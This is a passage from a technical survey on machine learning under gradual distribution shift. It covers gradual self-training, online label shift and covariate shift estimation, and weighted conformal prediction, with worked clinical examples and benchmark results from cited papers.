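For d = 10, m = 1,000 and a = 0.02, the best window contains 1,333 examples, 333 of them from before the change. This lowers the bound from 0.01 to 0.00875. If m is at most d/(2a), which is 250 here, the bound is lowest when the window covers the whole history.

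The learner usually knows neither m nor a. Forecasters often choose the window by backtesting, checking how well each candidate window would have predicted past data. Brock and Nagler's bound on the learning error holds for all candidate weights at once, so it still holds after backtesting has chosen among them. The drift error remains unknown because it depends on the next distribution.

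## Can gradual change replace new labels?

Unlabelled inputs often keep arriving long after labels stop. In *gradual domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled data only from the first distribution, P₀. It then receives unlabelled inputs from a chain of slowly changing distributions P₁, …, P_T and must do well on the last one. This is possible if the classes also form separate clusters that the learner can follow from step to step, but gradual change alone is not enough. The standard method, gradual self-training, labels each new batch with the current classifier and retrains on those labels. It has worked well on some image datasets, but its mistakes can multiply.

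### A moving threshold that leaves no trace

Suppose the inputs are always uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The threshold starts at 0.5 and moves by at most Δ per step. Consecutive distributions are then at most Δ apart in total variation distance, as the assumption of gradual change requires. But the distribution of the inputs never changes, so unlabelled data contain no information about where the threshold has moved.

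After T steps, the threshold may be at 0.5 − TΔ or at 0.5 + TΔ. These two possibilities give opposite labels to a share 2TΔ of the inputs. Any classifier mislabels each of these inputs in one of the two cases, so its error is at least TΔ in at least one case. A learner that ignores the unlabelled data and keeps the threshold at 0.5 has an error of at most TΔ, so the unlabelled data don't reduce the worst-case error. For Δ = 0.001, the error can reach 30% after 300 steps. With one noise-free label per step, a learner could keep the error to the order of √Δ, or about 3%.

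The problem is difficult because the threshold lies in the middle of the data. If no inputs ever fell within 0.05 of the threshold, the data would have a gap that moved with it, and the learner could use the gap to find the threshold without labels.

### Following the clusters

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) illustrates the method with two tight clusters, one for each class, on opposite sides of the origin. The source classifier is a straight line halfway between them. The clusters then rotate around the origin. Once they have turned more than 90 degrees, each is on the wrong side of the line, so the source classifier mislabels every point. After 180 degrees, the inputs look exactly as they did at the start but the labels have switched, so someone who has only the source data and the target inputs cannot detect the change.

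Now suppose the learner also receives unlabelled data after every 30 degrees of rotation. After the first step, both clusters are still on their original sides, so the source classifier labels them correctly. The learner uses these labels to fit a new line as far from the points as possible, and this line has also turned by 30 degrees. Six such steps give a perfect classifier at 180 degrees. The intermediate data show how far the clusters have turned, which the source and target data do not. Steps of 120 degrees would be too large, because each cluster would have crossed the line.

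In general, if S_t is the set of unlabelled inputs at step t, the new classifier is

h_t = the f in H with the lowest average loss on the pairs (x, h_{t−1}(x)), for x in S_t.

The labels h_{t−1}(x) are called *pseudo-labels*. Retraining on them could easily change nothing, since the old classifier already fits them. Kumar and colleagues show that moving the boundary requires both regularisation and hard labels. Regularisation, here a limit on the length of the weight vector, favours a boundary far from the data. Hard labels assign each example to one class or the other. If the learner instead uses the old classifier's probabilities as labels, the old classifier is already an optimal fit.

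### How mistakes multiply

Their guarantee for linear classifiers rests on three main assumptions:

- At every step, some linear classifier separates most of the data with a margin γ on each side of the boundary.
- Each class can turn into its next version without any point moving by more than ρ, where ρ is less than γ. This is a limit on the Wasserstein-infinity distance.
- The class frequencies stay the same.

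Both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) may change, so neither covariate shift nor label shift has to hold. The moving threshold violates the first and third assumptions.

Let α₀ be the source classifier's loss. The loss counts a mistake as 1 and a correct prediction inside the margin as a fraction, so it is never lower than the error rate. With n unlabelled examples per step, gradual self-training satisfies with high probability

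target loss ≤ β^(T+1) · (α₀ + a sampling error of order 1/√n), where β = 2/(1 − ρ/γ).

The factor β comes from a single step. The old classifier can mislabel a shifted point only if that point was within ρ of the boundary or already on the wrong side, and every such point had a loss of at least 1 − ρ/γ. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρ/γ. These wrong labels count twice because they can make the new classifier worse and also make its fit look better than it is.

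Since β is at least 2, ten steps multiply the initial loss by at least 2^11 = 2,048. A source loss of 1% then gives a bound above 2,000%, which is useless, and even a loss of 0.01% gives a bound of at least 20%. With a perfect source classifier and almost no movement, the bound falls below 50% only with at least 200 million unlabelled examples per step (for 95% confidence).

This pessimism is partly justified. Kumar and colleagues construct a chain of distributions on which the guaranteed loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. An initial loss of 1% becomes at least 16% after ten steps.

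Stronger assumptions about the shape of the classes can prevent this growth. Kumar and colleagues assumed that each class is a spherical normal distribution whose mean stays at least a distance B from the midpoint between the classes and moves by at most B/4 per step. They proved that, with a good starting classifier and unlimited unlabelled data, a version of self-training that searches only near the previous classifier finds the best classifier at every step. The starting classifier can be imperfect because each step corrects its errors.

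### Rotated digits and yearbook photographs

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on portraits from American high school yearbooks. The source digits were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the target digits by 55 to 60 degrees, and the intermediate digits by angles in between. The portrait task was to classify gender. The source set had 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935, the target set had 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, and the intermediate set had the 14,000 from the years between. The table shows a small neural network's average accuracy on the target data over five runs.

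| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, no adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third method used the same intermediate data as the fourth but ignored their order, so most of the gain on the digits came from using the data in order. The gain on the portraits was smaller. The source classifier was 98% accurate on photographs from its own period, and gradual self-training recovered just over a third of the accuracy it lost on later photographs.

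Regularisation and hard labels also mattered in practice. In another run of the digit experiment, accuracy was 83.8% with both, 45.8% without regularisation, and 44.1% with probabilities instead of hard labels. Without regularisation, accuracy stayed at about 55% even when the number of images rose from 2,000 to 20,000.

Kumar and colleagues also tested gradual change by raising the share of fully rotated images in the data by 5 percentage points at each of 20 steps, instead of slowly rotating all the digits. Successive distributions were at most 0.05 apart in total variation distance, but each newly rotated image jumped by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training on the target alone. Small steps in total variation are enough when new labels keep arriving, but self-training also needs each point to move only a little.

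### From exponential to linear growth

In these experiments, the method did far better than the exponential bound would suggest. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps:

target loss ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)).

ε₀ is the source loss, Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between consecutive distributions, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The proof assumes bounded inputs and a class of classifiers that has limited complexity and whose outputs on two inputs differ by at most R times the distance between them. If the loss changes no faster than the output or the label, the loss of any fixed classifier changes by at most √(R² + 1) · Δ in an average step. Fitting a new classifier to the old one's labels adds an error of order 1/√n. These errors add up instead of multiplying. The bound also depends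 on how far points move on average, so a few outliers affect it less than they affect the earlier bound, which uses the largest movement.

For ten steps with a source loss of 1%, Δ = 0.005 and 10,000 unlabelled examples per step, setting all constants to 1 gives

0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.003 = 0.163,

whereas the exponential bound is above 20.

However, the linear bound does not show that self-training helps. The limit on how fast the loss can change also applies to the source classifier, so even without adaptation its loss on the target is at most ε₀ + √(R² + 1) · TΔ. For the rotating clusters, the source classifier's loss rises from 0 to 1, so the path-length term must be at least 1, and the bound is uninformative in the case where gradual self-training succeeds. The formal analysis also uses the old classifier's raw outputs as pseudo-labels, which that classifier already fits perfectly.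 The exponential bound better explains why intermediate data help, because it stays at zero for separable clusters with unlimited data.

The linear bound suggests why an intermediate number of steps might be best. If the total path length TΔ is fixed, adding steps raises T/√n, because there are more rounds of fitting to imperfect labels, but lowers the last term, because there is more data. If C is the hidden factor in the last term, the sum of these two terms is lowest at T = (C/2)^(2/3), which is about 14 steps for C = 100 but less than one step for C = 1. The theory therefore does not determine the best number. If the average step size has an upper limit, the path length also sets a minimum number of steps.

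Wang, Li and Zhao tested the prediction on rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, the portraits, and a table of forest measurements ordered by distance to water. They repeated each experiment 20 times. In all four datasets, the target error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

### Generating the missing steps

Data from between the source and target distributions are often unavailable, so some methods generate them. *Optimal transport* pairs source points with target points so that the total distance between partners, usually measured as squared distance, is as small as possible. Moving every source point halfway towards its partner gives a distribution halfway along the shortest path between the two. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) recommends choosing intermediate distributions as close as possible to this path, since the linear bound grows with the length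 of the path they follow.

Other methods use flows, which move the points continuously. A common kind of flow moves each point towards regions where the target has more data than the current distribution. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* that this requires estimating the target's density. Errors in the estimate can push points into places where the target has almost no data. They instead divide the flow into steps, and at each step they search for a distribution close to both the current one and the target. They rewrite this search to use only averages over samples, with no density. The direct version trains two networks against each other, which is unstable, so they add an entropy term that lets them train the networks one after the other.

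But generated data cannot contain information that the source and target lack. Suppose the two clusters have rotated by 120 degrees. Each source cluster is then only 60 degrees from the target cluster of the opposite class, so optimal transport pairs those two. The generated path is short and smooth, and self-training along it gives every target point the wrong label. These methods therefore depend on the true path being close to the shortest one. Chen and colleagues adopt the usual assumptions of gradual domain adaptation and say explicitly that they do not discuss when those assumptions hold.

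Researchers can sometimes use knowledge of the subject to construct the intermediate data. Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026) study how to use data from one engineering structure to monitor the condition of another in *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*. They change the geometry of a simplified bridge step by step until it becomes a simplified aeroplane, simulate the structures in between, and pass pseudo-labels along the chain. In their case studies, this could give more accurate predictions than direct transfer. The intermediate data come from a physical model, so they can contain information that is missing from the bridge and aeroplane data.

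### How many steps, and where?

Two recent papers report methods with much higher accuracy than plain gradual self-training. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains on two neighbouring distributions at once and gradually shifts the weight from the earlier to the later one. It also updates the classifier after each small batch of pseudo-labels instead of labelling a whole dataset at once. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to move features from one distribution to the next, without using pseudo-labels. It requires the source classifier to still classify source examples correctly after the move. The table gives the target accuracies they report.

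| Method | Rotated digits | Shifted pixel values | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 74.0% | 82.6% | 73.5% |
| Optimal transport (*Gradual Domain Adaptation*) | 86.4% | 91.8% | 83.6% | 69.9% |
| Dynamic weighting (2025) | 97.6% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 74.2% |
| Flow matching (2026) | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |

The gains on the digits may be overstated. The first row's figures for rotated digits and portraits match one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but not their best results, which were 87.9% and 83.8%. Wang, Cao and colleagues also describe a target rotation of 45 degrees, which is easier than 60 degrees. On the portraits and the forest data, the newer methods gain at most 5 points over gradual self-training. On photographs with increasingly severe corruption, dynamic weighting had an average error of 15.5%, against 28.1% for gradual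 self-training, but an earlier method had reached 15.6%.

Huang and colleagues also tested where a single intermediate distribution should lie. They kept the source digits at 0 degrees and the target digits at 60, varied the angle of the intermediate digits, and trained with five random seeds for each angle. Accuracy was highest and most stable when the intermediate angle was near 30 degrees. It was lower and more variable when that angle was near 0 or 60, and lowest with no intermediate data.

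The linear bound does not predict this preference for the midpoint, because the total path length is about the same for every angle between 0 and 60. The exponential bound does predict it, although it applies to a different method. Suppose the two steps together cover 1.2 times the margin. In this bound, two equal steps multiply the loss by 5 · 5 = 25, while steps of 0.3 and 0.9 times the margin multiply it by 2.9 · 20 ≈ 57, with the factor of 20 coming from the larger step.

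The next table shows how the results of Huang and colleagues depend on the number and order of the intermediate distributions.

| Intermediate distributions | Rotated digits | Portraits | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| One | 95.1% | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| Two | 96.5% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Six | 97.0% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Full chain, neighbours swapped | 95.6% | 85.4% | 74.0% |
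| Full chain, random order | 92.8% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Full chain, reversed order | 90.7% | 79.8% | 69.2% |

On the rotated digits, intermediate data improve this method's accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 55 points for self-training in the 2020 experiments. The gain is smaller because the newer method already does well without intermediate data. Huang and colleagues describe the improvement from more distributions as consistent, but adding a single intermediate distribution lowered accuracy on the forest data by 2.4 points. Their error bound also requires P(Y|features) to be the same in every distribution, an assumption that gradual self-training does not need.

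The order of the intermediate distributions matters as much as the data themselves. Using the distributions in random order barely helped, and using them in reverse order hurt performance on every dataset. Yearbook photographs can be ordered by date, but in other applications the learner may have to guess the order.

### Crossing classes and accumulating errors

Self-training can also give clusters the wrong labels. Suppose a measurement averages 4 in one class and 6 in the other, and the two classes are equally common and equally spread out. The averages drift together, meet at 5 and separate again until they are back at 4 and 6. The classes may have crossed or turned back, and the unlabelled data are identical in both cases. Any classifier's error rate in one case and its error rate in the other therefore add up to 1. Kumar and colleagues rule out this situation by requiring the class means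 to stay well apart.

Stable class frequencies can help if they are unequal. If one class still makes up 70% of the examples, it is the larger cluster. A few new labels would also show which cluster is which class. If a classifier's error rate is known to be either 5% or 95%, checking whether it is right on most of three random labelled examples identifies the correct rate with a probability of over 99%.

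Changes in class frequencies cause a different problem. If one of two classes disappears for a while, all correct pseudo-labels belong to the other class, so no examples keep the boundary in place on the missing class's side. When that class returns, its examples may fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

Errors can accumulate even when the distribution does not change. Kumar and colleagues show that one round of self-training on the same distribution can double the loss, and that T rounds raise it to at most T + 1 times its original value. Keeping the old classifier would leave the loss unchanged. Adapting is therefore a risk when the distribution may not have changed.

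Early mistakes are especially harmful because every later step builds on them. When Huang and colleagues skipped training on the first third of the steps for the portraits, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.1%. Skipping the last third lowered it only to 86.1%.

These limits are easy to overlook in applications. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses pseudo-labels to keep malware detectors up to date, cites Kumar and colleagues' theorem and concludes that adapting over many steps improves exponentially on direct adaptation. But the theorem's bound on the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem also requires the share of malware to stay constant and each program's features to move by less than the margin, and malware authors have no reason to meet either condition.

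## What do the two assumptions achieve together?

If a learner assumes only that change is gradual, it still needs new labels, because the relation between inputs and labels may be drifting. Conditional invariance lets it adapt without labels, but only if it has enough inputs from the new distribution, and a stream may supply only a few before the distribution changes again. With both assumptions, the learner can pool recent unlabelled inputs to track whatever is changing. This works well when only the class frequencies drift, because there are few numbers to track, but it is harder when the input distribution drifts. If the supposedly stable conditional distribution drifts too, predictions may get steadily worse with no sign of it in the unlabelled data, and even a few labels become very useful.

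### Estimating the current error without labels

*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the problem of online label shift. The learner trains a classifier on labelled source data and then receives one unlabelled input per step. The class frequencies can change at every step, but P(X|Y) stays the same. One of the paper's examples is a model that distinguishes flu from hay fever, whose relative frequencies depend on the season.

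The current risk of a classifier h is

R_t(h) = Σ_y Q_t(Y=y) · (error rate of h on class y).

Under label shift, the error rate on each class stays the same, so the learner can measure it on source data. Only the class frequencies are unknown, and the learner can get an unbiased estimate of them from even a single input by inverting the confusion matrix.

In the clinic, one positive test gives an estimated prevalence of (1 − 0.10)/0.70 = 129%, and one negative test gives −14%. Both are impossible, but when 31% of tests are positive, the estimates average 30%, which is correct. The rule that follows the test result is wrong for 20% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so its estimated risk is 23% after a positive test and 9% after a negative one. These estimates average 13%, which is also correct.

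A learner can use these estimates in place of observed losses. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses them to update all of a model's parameters. Negative frequency estimates can make the estimated risk non-convex, which would normally undermine the guarantees for gradient methods. The paper proves that its guarantees still hold because the risk estimate is unbiased and the true risk is convex.

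### The clinic as a stream

Suppose the clinic tests 100 patients a day and never learns who is ill. Prevalence is near 30% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. An estimate from one day's tests has a standard error of √(0.31 · 0.69/100)/0.70 = 0.066. Averaging the estimates from r days reduces this to 0.066/√r, but the average lags behind the current prevalence by about 0.00025r.

| Days averaged | Standard error (points) | Lag (points) | Sum |
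|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 26 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 365 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The best window is about 26 days, with a combined error of about 2 points. If we assumed label shift but not gradual change, we could justify using only the current day's tests, and the error would be 6.6 points.

If the clinic learned every patient's true condition the next day, the best window would be about 20 days and the error would be 1.5 points, so labels would help only a little. The quality of the test matters more. With a true positive rate of 0.55 and a false positive rate of 0.45, the best window is 100 days and the error is 7.5 points.

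An error of 2 points does little harm here. If the clinic estimated the prevalence at 28% instead of 30%, it would tell patients with a positive test that their risk is 76% instead of 77%. However, estimating the test's error rates from 1,000 source patients, as in the earlier example, adds a typical error of about 2 points, and more streaming data will not reduce it.

### Regret with and without labels

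Wu and colleagues compared their learner with the best single correction for the whole period. Bai and colleagues used the stricter standard of dynamic regret and obtained a bound of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the class frequencies. Their method doesn't need V as an input. It runs several learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with the lowest estimated risk so far. The number of learners grows only with log T.

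That guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out decision trees and most neural networks. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, removed this requirement by leaving the source classifier unchanged and correcting its outputs with the estimated frequencies. The learner then only has to track k numbers from noisy observations. Existing methods, which combine averages over different periods, can do this with a total squared error of order T^(1/3)V^(2/3). Since the extra risk at each step is at most proportional to the size of the error, and not to its square, the regret is at most of order

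√(T · T^(1/3)V^(2/3)) = T^(2/3)V^(1/3).

Baby and colleagues proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithms.

They also studied a learner that starts without source data but sees the labels after each prediction. Its regret is of order

T^(2/3)V^(1/3) + √(T log|H|),

again up to logarithms. The first term is the same, but they warn that the two results are not directly comparable. The learner without labels competes with the source classifier after a perfect correction for the class frequencies, whereas the learner with labels competes with the best classifier in H. If the source classifier is poor, the first learner can have little regret and still make many mistakes.

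The second bound shows the benefit of assuming label shift as well as gradual change when labels are available. Under gradual change alone, the learner must discard old examples, so drift increases the error more when the class of predictors is complex. Old examples remain useful after reweighting under label shift, and the complexity of the class appears only in the second term, as it would for a fixed distribution. For d = 1,000, an average change of 0.00001 per step and 10 million steps, with constants set to 1 and log|H| replaced by d, the error is about 0.03 per step, compared with 0.2 under gradual change alone.

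### Tests with drifting class frequencies

Wu and colleagues tested their methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For 100,000 steps, the stream alternated between a mixture with 55% dogs and one with 55% cats. In each mixture, the other nine classes made up 5% each. The table shows the average error in percent.

| Method | Switch every 100 steps | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 |
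|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed correction | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Window of 100 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Window of 1,000 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Window of 10,000 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
| Gradient descent | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

Each window did worst when it was as long as the time between switches, because for half of the time, most of its data were out of date. In a test with real drift, Wu and colleagues classified 58,437 computer science papers by field in order of submission. Gradient descent lowered the error from 27.2% to 25.5%, about the same error as with the best fixed correction, but a window of 100 papers raised it to 30.1%. A hundred papers are too few to estimate the frequencies of 23 fields.

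Knowing the pattern of change can help. Bai and colleagues gave their method a forecast of the next step's risk. On synthetic data with regular switches, a forecast that used the periodicity lowered the error from 4.3% to 3.4%. Poor forecasts do not worsen the order of the regret bound.

Baby and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps with ten unlabelled examples each. In the results below, the class frequencies switched at random times. The last column shows the error of a correction that uses the true frequencies.

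| Data | No adaptation | Average of whole history | Baby and colleagues | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 11% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Satellite images | 13% | 10% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| Clothing images | 15% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| Research papers | 23% | 20% | 19% | 7.7% |

Their method improved on a plain average of the whole history by only about one point, and a large gap to the true frequencies remained. Random switches are hard because they violate the assumption of gradual change, which makes recent data informative. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no algorithm can avoid some extra error when the current distribution is very different from all earlier ones.

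### Drifting inputs

Under covariate shift, the learner has to track the importance weight of every source example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* that the average excess risk of weighted learning is at most twice the average error of the weights, plus a term of order 1/√N up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of labelled source examples.

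One new patient gives an unbiased, if very noisy, estimate of prevalence. There is generally no such estimate of a weight function, because one patient shows very little about how common every other kind of patient has become. But a new input does give an unbiased estimate of how well any candidate weight function fits the current data. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep training logistic models to distinguish source inputs from current ones. The models cover time intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and the method gives more influence to those that have recently done well. With V now measuring the total change in the input distribution, the average excess risk is of order

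1/√N + max( (V/T)^(1/3), 1/√T ),

up to logarithms. The rate has the same cube root as before, and Zhang and colleagues argue that seeing the labels after each prediction would hardly improve it.

The rates are equal, but the error also depends on the number of unknowns. The theorem assumes that the weights are bounded and that their logarithm is a linear function of a fixed set of features, which reduces an unknown function to a limited list of numbers. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so without such an assumption there are 1,023 unknown frequencies, compared with one in the clinic. The error of the best window grows with the cube root of the number of unknowns, so for the same drift rate it is about ten times as large. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise concludes that even estimating an average efficiently under covariate shift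 requires restrictions on the function or the densities.

Well-specified models need no weights, so Zhang and colleagues intend their method for models too simple to fit P(Y|X) everywhere. They tested it over 10,000 rounds, with five unlabelled inputs in each round. The next table gives the average error over five runs when the input distribution switched at random between two alternatives.

| Data | No weights | Weights from current round | Weights from whole history | Zhang and colleagues |
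|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 40.9% | 40.3% | 42.1% | 39.1% |
| Breast cancer | 11.7% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Digits | 11.3% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Objects | 33.2% | 33.0% | 31.2% | 30.7% |

The diabetes results varied more between runs than between methods. When the breast cancer inputs changed slowly and steadily, using the whole history gave a lower error (3.6%) than the adaptive method (4.6%).

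Zhang and colleagues also used yearbook portraits, with labelled photographs from before 1945 and a chronological stream of unlabelled ones from later years. Weights based on the whole history worked well at first, but the errors grew large after about 400 rounds. The adaptive method did best overall. Covariate shift is only an approximation here, because P(Y|X) also changes if a hairstyle once typical of girls becomes common among boys.

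### New classes and simultaneous shifts

Some recent work keeps the label shift assumption and improves the tracking. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) uses an online version of EM. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) uses EM to correct the outputs of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. The paper describes correcting covariate shift at the same time as challenging, and does not attempt it.

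A new class can mislead these methods. Suppose patients arrive with a new disease, and half of them test positive. The clinic's formula counts every seven of them as four patients with the old disease and three healthy ones, and the clinic cannot detect the error from the test results alone. Richer inputs may make the new class recognisable. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates the new class's frequency from a fixed batch of data, assuming that the known classes look the same as before. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) allows the known classes to change too, and shows that conditions that suffice under label shift are then not enough to identify the new class.

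### When the stable part drifts as well

Suppose the disease slowly changes, so that the test's sensitivity falls by 0.1 points a day, from 80% to 60% over 200 days. Meanwhile, prevalence rises from 30% to 42%. If the two changes keep pace with each other, the share of positive tests stays at 31% throughout:

0.30 · 0.80 + 0.70 · 0.10 = 0.42 · 0.60 + 0.58 · 0.10 = 0.31.

The clinic's estimate of prevalence therefore stays at 30%. The stream of test results has exactly the same distribution as if nothing had changed, so no analysis of it could detect the change. By the end, 24% of patients with a negative test are ill, but the clinic still tells them their risk is 9%.

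Gradual change doesn't prevent this. It limits how much the sensitivity can change in a day, but the clinic keeps using error rates measured at the start, so the small changes add up.

### A few labels a day

Suppose a laboratory checks the true condition of five randomly chosen patients with negative tests each day, or 100 patients every 20 days. The clinic would expect about 9 of each 100 to be ill. It would find about 15 around day 100 and about 23 around day 200, the latter far more than chance could explain. Checking 5 of the roughly 69 negative tests a day is enough to detect a change that cannot be detected from thousands of unlabelled results.

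Labels can also replace the assumption of label shift. If the laboratory instead checks five patients a day chosen at random from all 100, the clinic can estimate prevalence from these patients alone. With prevalence rising by 0.05 points a day, the best window is about 55 days and gives an error of about 4 points, twice the error from unlabelled tests when label shift holds. But this estimate does not depend on the test's sensitivity, whereas the estimate from unlabelled tests is off by 12 points after 200 days in the example above.

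The same calculation applies to learning a classifier under gradual change. If only one example in 20 has a label, the distribution can move 20 times as far between labelled examples, so the error bound, which is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), grows by a factor of 20^(1/3), or about 2.7.

A learner could use the labels to update the test's error rates and the unlabelled results to track prevalence. Bai et al. and Zhang et al. both left the use of a few labels in the stream to future work.

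## Do prediction intervals stay valid under each assumption?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called its coverage. *Conformal prediction* builds such intervals around any model's predictions, using the model's errors on held-out data. The intervals have the chosen coverage if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Under covariate shift, importance weights on the held-out errors restore this guarantee if the weights are known. Under gradual change, an interval based mostly on recent errors loses only a little coverage. Without either assumption, a method can still guarantee the chosen coverage on average over a long period, but not at any particular time.

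### Ranking the errors

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Its errors for nine held-out patients, in days and in order of size, are

0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5, 4.0.

For an 80% interval, conformal prediction takes the eighth-smallest of the nine errors, 2.5 days, and reports the model's prediction plus or minus that amount. The new patient's unknown error is the tenth. If all ten patients come independently from one distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The interval contains the true length of stay if the new error is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8/10.

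With n held-out errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the method uses the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The argument requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the n held-out examples and the new one is equally likely. Coverage holds even if the model is poor, but its large errors will make the intervals wide.

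This coverage is an average over possible held-out samples and over patients. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) cites a bound on how much coverage varies between samples. With about 1,000 held-out errors, the average difference between the true coverage and the target is at most 1.7 percentage points. Coverage can vary much more between patients. Suppose the intervals cover 95% of young patients and 45% of old ones. Overall coverage is 90% if 10% of patients are old, but falls to 70% if half are, even though nothing has changed within either group.

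Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every kind of patient would be safer. However, when the inputs are continuous, any method that does so for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*).

### Weighting the errors under covariate shift

Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct the overall coverage with importance weights. Each held-out error gets a share in proportion to its weight. The new input x also gets a share, which the method places at infinity because the new error is unknown:

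share of error i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)),

share at infinity = w(x) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)).

The interval extends far enough on each side of the prediction to include errors with a total share of 1 − α.

The ranking argument carries over to covariate shift. Suppose we know all n + 1 examples but not which one came from the target distribution. The probability that it was example i is proportional to w(X_i). The new error is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 errors with these probabilities, and the coverage is at least 1 − α for any model. The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor. There is no general upper limit on the coverage, because one example with a very large weight can push it well above 1 − α.

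If the share at infinity exceeds α, the interval is infinite. Suppose the source sample contains 18 young patients and 2 old ones, with the earlier weights of 0.56 for each young patient and 5 for each old one. The 20 patients' weights sum to 20, so a new old patient has a share of 5/25 = 20%, and a 90% interval for this patient is infinite. With 1,000 source patients in the same proportions, the share is 0.5%, so the interval is finite.

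More data help less when the overlap is poor. For the two normal distributions whose means differ by 3, roughly half of the target inputs would still get an infinite interval with 1,000 source examples. A correct linear model could predict well at these inputs, but conformal prediction does not assume that the model is correct, and the source contains too few examples from that region to estimate how large the model's errors are there.

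Estimated weights weaken the guarantee. If the learner estimates them from separate data, the guarantee applies to a hypothetical target that has those weights. Real coverage can be lower by up to the total variation distance between the hypothetical and real input distributions. Suppose the hospital estimates that 40% of target patients are old when 50% are. The distance is 0.1, so coverage could fall from 90% to 80%, but the closer the coverage in the two groups, the smaller the loss. Intervals that cover 98% of young patients and 78% of old ones have 90% coverage in the hypothetical target and 88% in the real one. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) states a similar guarantee in terms of the average relative error of the weights, and uses a low effective sample size as a warning sign.

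*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimating the weights can also help, by reducing the large-sample variance below that of the true weights, if the model for the weights is simple and is fitted using the held-out inputs. Suppose that 12% of the held-out patients are old by chance, instead of 10%. The true weights then give old patients 55% of the total weight, while weights estimated from this sample give them the correct 50%.

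Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data so that two of the five inputs had different distributions than in the training data. The table shows the average coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data, with a target of 90%.

| Test data | Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
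| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Covariate shift | None | 82.2% |
| Covariate shift | True | 90.8% |
| Covariate shift | Estimated | 91.0% |

Estimating the weights with logistic regression or with random forests, a more flexible method, gave the same average coverage, but random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals, and about 2% of the cases would have had infinite weights without a limit on the estimated probabilities. The test was fairly easy, since there were only five inputs and logistic regression could represent the true weights exactly.

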